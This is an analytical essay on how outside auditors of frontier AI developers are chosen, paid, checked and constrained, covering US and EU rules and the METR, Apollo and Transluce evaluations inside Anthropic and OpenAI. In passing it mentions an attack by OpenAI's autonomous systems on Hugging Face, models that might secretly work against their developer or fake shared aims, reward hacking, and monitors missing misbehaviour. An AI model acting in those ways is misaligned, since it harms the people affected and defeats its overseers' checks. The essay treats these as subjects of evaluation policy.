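The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further in some ways. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with frontier AI companies. It also opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. This would rule out bounties, and a strict reading might also rule out vigilant incentives, even though those depend only on whether the findings were right. A regime that paid for accuracy would need a narrower version of this rule.

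### Whistleblowers and legal protection

An auditor's own staff often know long before an inspector does whether the team skipped a test, ignored a strange result or softened a conclusion. If inspectors find 25% of failures and whistleblowers independently report 20%, the chance of discovering a failure rises to 40%. The payment auditors need then falls from 4 to 2.5.

In the United States, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. An AI regime could offer a similar reward for reports about auditors. The main weakness of paying auditors themselves through bounties is that they may not recover the cost of expensive tools if good behaviour leaves them with nothing to report. Whistleblowers don't need to buy such tools, so rewarding them avoids this problem.

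Whistleblowers can't help with dangers that nobody noticed, though, and their reports may be wrong or malicious. They also need protection from lawsuits, because much of their evidence will be a developer's confidential information. Auditors need similar protection, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes legal safe harbours among the terms that evaluators should agree with developers before they start.

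Brundage and colleagues would give such protection only to auditors who follow established best practices, and they want to ensure that someone is still liable for harm. An auditor could then test a model aggressively without fear of a lawsuit, but could still be liable if it carelessly approved a dangerous one.

### Who checks the checker?

An inspector can be lazy, biased or corrupt, just like an auditor. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from people at the board, some of whom wanted jobs at KPMG or had already moved there, and gave the firm a chance to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. Someone inside KPMG reported the scheme, and in 2019 the firm agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the leak and cheating on training exams.

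Each body added to check the auditors may itself need checking, so the layers can multiply indefinitely. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body, a fund administrator, a standards body, validation institutions, a body to certify evaluators and another to accredit the certifier. That is a lot of institutions for such a small field, and many of their staff would have to come from the audit firms.

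Each extra layer of checking also adds less value than the one before. Raising the discovery probability from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the payment auditors need from 10 to 5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the payment only from 1.25 to 1.11. A first inspectorate could therefore be very valuable, but a second one to watch it would justify its cost only if it made the first much more diligent.

The chain of oversight can reasonably stop once the remaining questions don't require AI expertise. An auditor has to judge whether a model is dangerous, which is very hard. Inspectors have the somewhat easier job of judging whether the auditor's evidence supports its report. Whoever oversees the inspectors can ask whether they carried out the checks they promised, chose them at random and followed up on what they found. A legislative committee or a public spending watchdog could answer those questions from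 records.

This is another reason for an inspectorate to commit to a level of checking in advance. Almost anyone can find out whether it kept a promise to examine 20% of audits at random, but only another expert can say whether it chose well if it used its own judgement about which audits to examine.

Outsiders can also do some of the checking, but they are more likely to challenge false alarms than missed dangers. A developer harmed by a false alarm will complain and has lawyers to help. When an auditor misses a danger, the developer is happy with the result and the people at risk don't know about it. Independent researchers, rival auditors and the auditor's own staff should therefore also have the right to request a review of an audit.

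Politicians are at the top of any official chain of oversight. The PCAOB answers to the SEC, and in 2010 the Supreme Court made it easier for the SEC to remove the board's members. The Federation of American Scientists argues that more recent rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies and opened them to partisan influence. If the government wants lenient audits, another layer of inspectors it appoints won't help much. Leniency would be harder to hide if several auditors examined each developer and could say publicly where they disagreed, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends.

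## What current laws and agreements require of AI auditors

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state with a law requiring frontier developers to undergo outside audits, starting in 2028. The federal government has a voluntary accord with six companies, and the European Union has both a binding law and a voluntary code.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

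- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Because the board committee is still part of the company, an auditor that reported only to the committee would be doing a contracted review rather than a third-party audit. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

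Desai objects that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore design a developer's safety controls and then be hired to judge whether they work.

The companies agreed on dates in early December. By the end of that month, each is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also awkward, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors will check.

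The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them much influence over what their own auditors will check. The public deadlines are still useful, because anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is.

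### Illinois requires audits

Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit of large AI developers, though California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit rule, part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

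The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet the thresholds, whichever is later. In this governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly means publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting risks honestly. Because the developer writes the framework, a company that promised only weak tests could run all of them and get a good report on a dangerous model.

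The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. This rules out both a bonus for a clean report and a bounty for finding problems, but the auditor may still want to please the developer to win next year's contract. The state could still offer a bounty or a vigilant incentive, because the ban applies only to what the developer pays.

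Illinois has no certification for AI auditors and doesn't require developers to change auditors. Gujarat's old rules for pollution auditors were stricter on paper in both respects.

In Illinois, auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may make them work on its premises and stop them from taking notes or keeping copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the same version to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but they have a right only to the redacted copy. Someone who later wanted to check the auditor's work might therefore have very little to examine.

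If a developer skips the audit, the maximum fine is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a single audit with direct evidence would cost, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. The law sets no fine for poor auditing.

The X Radio reports that lawmakers made late amendments to clarify the auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. The amendments also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

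Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal rule instead of Illinois's, if the state judges it at least equivalent. The federal rule would have to require independent audits as strict as the state's. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary and leaves much undefined.

### California and Virginia focus on the auditors

California's frontier AI law doesn't require an audit, but the state has passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Transparency Coalition. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The register comes with standards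 for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813. It would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and one for companies that go well beyond it. The commission would also have developed procedures to suspend auditors or end their registration. Working groups may produce equally good standards, but somebody then has to adopt and enforce them. GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a copy of the bill from before it passed, also called for each IVO to report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting at least a year after its designation.

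Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors, which California plans to do without requiring audits itself. The two approaches may complement each other, because several frontier developers are based in California and auditors who work there to meet the Illinois rule will probably have to register.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

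### The draft Great American AI Act

The strongest American proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would issue the licences.

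These auditors would have a harder job than those in Illinois because they would judge whether a developer's safety framework and other precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows the framework. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To get a licence, an auditor would have to show the Center its tests and its plan for keeping them up to date.

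The draft would require the Center to revoke an auditor's licence if the Center found that models the auditor had verified did not reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The draft makes no exception for auditors that did careful work.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the Center learns of a quarter of the failures an auditor misses. A good auditor that detects 60% of dangerous models would then have a 1% chance of losing its licence on each audit, or 18% over 20 audits. An auditor that detects nothing would have a 40% chance over 20 audits. The bad auditor's risk is higher, as it should be, but nearly one good auditor in five would also lose its licence. The Center might avoid this by being slow to conclude that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, but that would also protect bad auditors.

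Under the draft, an auditor would risk little besides its licence. The draft protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a US law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments, and the draft's text still contains a stray reference to a "covered countermeasure". The draft sets no fines for auditors, although developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations such as failing to hire one.

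**The licence loses value over time.** The audit rules would expire three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed them. If the first audits took place after a year, there would be time for about five rounds. An auditor with four clients would have 16 later audits to lose during the first round and none during the last. At a profit of $100,000 per audit, the licence would be worth $1.6 million in the first round. Under the earlier assumptions of a $500,000 profit gap and a 25% chance of discovery, the licence would have to be worth more than $2 million to deter an auditor, so the threat of losing it would be too weak even in the first round.

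The Center could order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Of the American measures, this comes closest to a back-check. However, the developer would arrange the second audit, and the draft doesn't require a different auditor, so the same firm could end up confirming its own work.

The draft would also require auditors to tell the Center within seven days of learning that one of their earlier favourable findings no longer holds. Like a vigilant incentive, this requirement could discourage honesty, because the report could help the Center build a case for revoking the auditor's licence.

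The Center would need skilled staff for all of this. The draft authorises $100 million a year for three years, enough to employ more than 300 people at $300,000 each. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. But the money would also have to cover the Center's other work, including evaluating foreign AI systems and developing ways to detect synthetic images.

Another clause could unintentionally weaken the scheme. It bars governments from regulating an activity using information that companies gave the Center about it. But the draft also directs the Center to refer problems found in audits for enforcement. Congress would need to make clear that the restriction doesn't apply to audits.

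The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Illinois might therefore be unable to enforce its audit rule, at least until the federal law expired.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own AI bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let evaluators work without a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

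Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. They have a point about auditors, because the bill wouldn't license them and the government would therefore have no licence to revoke. But there are no agreed criteria for licensing AI evaluators yet, and a bad licensing test could exclude good evaluators. Anthropic would also be subject to the law it was helping to write. Critics objected, too, that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

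### External evaluators in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Companies commit to that by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

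Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are studying, experience in testing models and adequate information security. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't appoint one. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

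The second exception is sensible when there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The EU's AI Office would need to check both those terms and whether the developer had advertised.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It may use these powers when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or to investigate a serious risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

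An evaluation by the AI Office could find a danger that an earlier evaluator missed. But the fines apply to developers, and the code has no penalty for the evaluator.

### How the measures compare

Virginia's study and Anthropic's draft settle too little to compare. The table applies the six questions for any audit regime to the other measures.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does the pay depend on? | What may the auditor see and publish? | Who tests its detection rate? | Who checks the auditor? |
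|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | The developer | No rule | No access rule; reports go to a board committee | Nobody | Nobody outside the company |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | Anything except the audit's results | All necessary materials; the developer publishes a redacted report | Nobody | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The client, if it wants an audit | The client | Standards still to come | Standards still to come | Standards still to come | The state keeps a register |
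| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | No rule yet | Unredacted materials, staff and systems; reports go to the government | Nobody, but the government reviews methods and can order repeat audits | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer; the AI Office can appoint experts for its own evaluations | Usually the developer | No rule | Enough access to test the model; results go to the AI Office | Nobody | Nobody directly, but the AI Office can test the model again |

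None of these measures ties an auditor's pay to what it detects, and none tests an auditor's detection rate. Only the draft Great American AI Act would penalise an auditor for missing a failure, by revoking its licence. California could still add such rules when it writes its standards.

The developer also chooses its auditor wherever an audit is expected. No measure in the table adopts the reforms that researchers tried in Gujarat, which were random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool and pay for accuracy. The American draft and the EU allow something like back-checks, but neither requires them on a regular sample of audits.

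### What happened in New York City

New York City has tried a loosely specified audit rule for a different kind of AI, automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can do badly in the audit and stay in use.

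In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, and those that think they are exempt publish nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish them from employers that ignore the law.

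Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits. They concluded that the law failed to define key points, including what makes an auditor independent. Auditors, software vendors and employers filled in the gaps themselves, in ways that did not protect job applicants.

New York City did little to find offenders. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints but received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

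That second review in effect rechecked the regulator's work. If all 17 cases were real violations, the department had caught about 6% of them. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

Illinois defines large developers by computing power and revenue, so a frontier company can't easily decide that the audit rule doesn't apply to it. Audit quality is likely to be the harder problem. An auditor hired by the developer will decide what counts as substantial compliance, and the state has no programme for checking that decision.

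### How strict should the rules be?

People who want strict rules worry that a weak audit is worse than none, because a developer can point to a clean report instead of answering awkward questions from customers and lawmakers. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The White House accord would allow this. Illinois might too, because its auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good.

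Others worry that governments will set standards before anyone knows how to test AI properly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. It also points out that experts disagree about which risks matter most and nobody can fully predict how people will use or misuse an AI system. A law that named particular tests might force auditors to keep running them long after they became useless.

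Strict rules could also exclude the few people who can do the work. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of qualified auditors to be small at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Traditional audit firms may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence. If each audit took five specialists six months, auditing ten developers would take 25 person-years a year in Illinois and 50 under the draft federal law. A field with a few hundred employees could do that work, but not if the rules disqualified most of them.

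New York's law offers some support to both camps. Auditors could follow its precisely specified calculation and still miss kinds of unfairness that the ratio doesn't capture. But most of the law's failures had little to do with immature science. The city let employers decide whether the law covered them, waited for complaints and set low fines.

The two camps disagree less about rules for auditors' conduct than about rules for their tests. Even before the science of AI evaluation is settled, a government could ban auditors from checking their own consulting work, require them to keep records, and stop developers from choosing which of several audits to publish. The risk of setting standards too early applies mainly to rules about which tests to run and what result counts as safe.

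Under the draft Great American AI Act, auditors would propose their own testing methods and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete, but officials would have to judge the methods largely from a written plan. Officials could instead give applicants models with planted flaws and license those who find enough of them, regardless of their tools, size or audit experience. This would be expensive, but officials could reduce the cost by using the same set of flaws for all applicants who take the test at the same time.

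## Judging the 2026 evaluations inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While governments were still working out how to license auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These embedded evaluators can use internal systems and read internal documents. In September 2026, both companies promised them access similar to an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise, although it kept most of the resulting evidence private.

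### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outsiders would have continuing access to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared these outsiders to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it.

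Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Boero (2026) also stresses the lack of a veto in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

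Anthropic has also published criteria for choosing evaluators. Evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They also need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic pays Accenture, but Accenture is large enough that it arguably meets the financial criterion. Operational dependence is harder to judge. Accenture's consultants help other companies adopt AI, and it is unclear how much of that work relies on Anthropic's models. Accenture also has less access than METR and less freedom to publish, so a favourable report from Accenture deserves less weight than one from METR on the same question. Accenture might still be good at checking whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, which takes many people but less specialised knowledge.

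### METR's report of November 2026

METR's first big report under high access was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, development could become too fast for people to supervise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, about half a person-year in total. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

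METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

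When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon.

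Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to list what was redacted and to disclose whether its findings depended on it. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

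That matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. A second team could have reached a noticeably different figure from the same material, so readers need a second opinion more than they would if the evidence were a simple count.

### What access revealed

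The redactions make it easy to overlook what METR learned from its access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

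METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but readers would probably have assumed the figure was further below two. An auditor who saw only the public version could not have corrected that impression.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is useful to have in public because a warning threshold is supposed to prompt preparation before the risk becomes serious.

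Anthropic also controlled which questions METR could pursue. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But this control would let a company cancel the checks it expects to fail. METR could disclose the cancellation, which gives Anthropic some reason not to cancel checks often.

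Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

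On the same day, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a reasonable response to Anthropic's argument, since members of Parliament don't build frontier models. But a committee could leak, and most of its members would need expert help to interpret the evidence. A technically skilled government body bound by secrecy could better check METR's reasoning, if Anthropic agreed to show it the material.

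### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
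| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors has only preliminary agreement |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings |
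| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This is a good design because each claim could turn out to be false. To assess the last one, Apollo will have to find out how much OpenAI's monitoring misses.

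But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was out of action for a week. Apollo could publish this if the system's records showed the gap or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of any fact that only its employees' memories can support.

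Goodfire's work looks more like a contracted review than a third-party audit, since it mostly reports to the company whose models it examines. Mowshowitz reaches much the same conclusion, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but an evaluator that its client might buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that client.

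### Six weeks for Transluce

Transluce published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI before starting work. From early December, its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. They can read the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can also run some of their own tests.

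Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. It also approves each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for screening, but a company could use them to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI refuses. It has made no similar promise about rejected staff, though it could easily add one.

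Transluce controls the wording of its report, and OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious than the redactions. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its testers and the released models don't, its public report would cover only the released models and could be entirely favourable. Because the report would look the same whether the internal model was safe or dangerous, the public detection rate for internal-only models is zero, however skilled Transluce is.

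OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secret what it is building, but it could accept a less restrictive rule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then drew on its tests in a public report. Under this approach, companies could still block important details, but the public would learn something about their internal models.

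Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while negotiating the access it needs for its second.

### The six questions

Put to METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI, the six questions for any audit regime give these answers:

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
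|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, with free AI use and office space from Anthropic | Transluce, with computing and office space from OpenAI |
| What does the pay depend on? | There is no fee, but Anthropic decides on future access | There is no fee, but OpenAI decides on future access |
| What may the evaluator see and publish? | Broad access; Anthropic may redact but not veto | Selected models and tests; OpenAI may request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models is public |
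| Who tests its detection rate? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who checks the evaluator? | Nobody with power over it; METR discloses its conflicts | Nobody with power over it; Transluce will document its conditions under the AEF-1 standard |

Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's on access and publication. Both improve on hiring an auditor in the ordinary way, because neither company can use a fee to reward a lenient report, but neither arrangement measures how much the evaluator misses.

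Embedding should make hidden tests with planted flaws easier to run, because the evaluator already works inside the company. A third party would have to run them, since the company could make a test impossibly hard and use the failure to discredit the evaluator's criticisms.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

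The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right because they haven't seen the messages or the investigation's findings. A researcher who has a duty to talk to an evaluator can still share something improperly. But the dismissals could weaken audits even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Employees who saw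 Korbak lose that job may decide it is safer to tell evaluators less.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo add to the problem. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would put off most people who wanted to raise a concern about their managers. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would protect honest staff and make real leaks easier to identify.

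### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Most of the criticism NPR gathered is that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly. None of them can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have failed to ask about. Korbak called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

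OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

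OpenAI has a point about standards, and a pilot with narrow limits is a normal way to begin. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to know what access its own employees have. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has every reason to present the agreement favourably. Mowshowitz's view seems the fairest. He welcomes the assessments, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but insists that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

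Narrow access isn't always worse. Six people with a clear question and the right records may learn more in four months than they would from browsing thousands of messages. But narrow access works best for dangers somebody has already thought of. If OpenAI had left a danger off the list of subjects, the assessors would have had little chance of finding it.

### What an unpaid evaluator still depends on

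METR takes no cash from the companies it evaluates, but Gyges argues that it isn't independent of Anthropic. The argument rests on several kinds of dependence, some much stronger than others.

**Loss of access** is the most serious risk, because an evaluator without access has nothing to evaluate. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic could presumably turn down a non-profit too.

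A company that dismissed METR after a critical report would attract bad publicity, which gives METR some protection. The company would attract much less if it let the work finish and then offered narrower terms next time. A law giving evaluators a right of access for a fixed period would remove most of the pressure this puts on them, whoever paid them.

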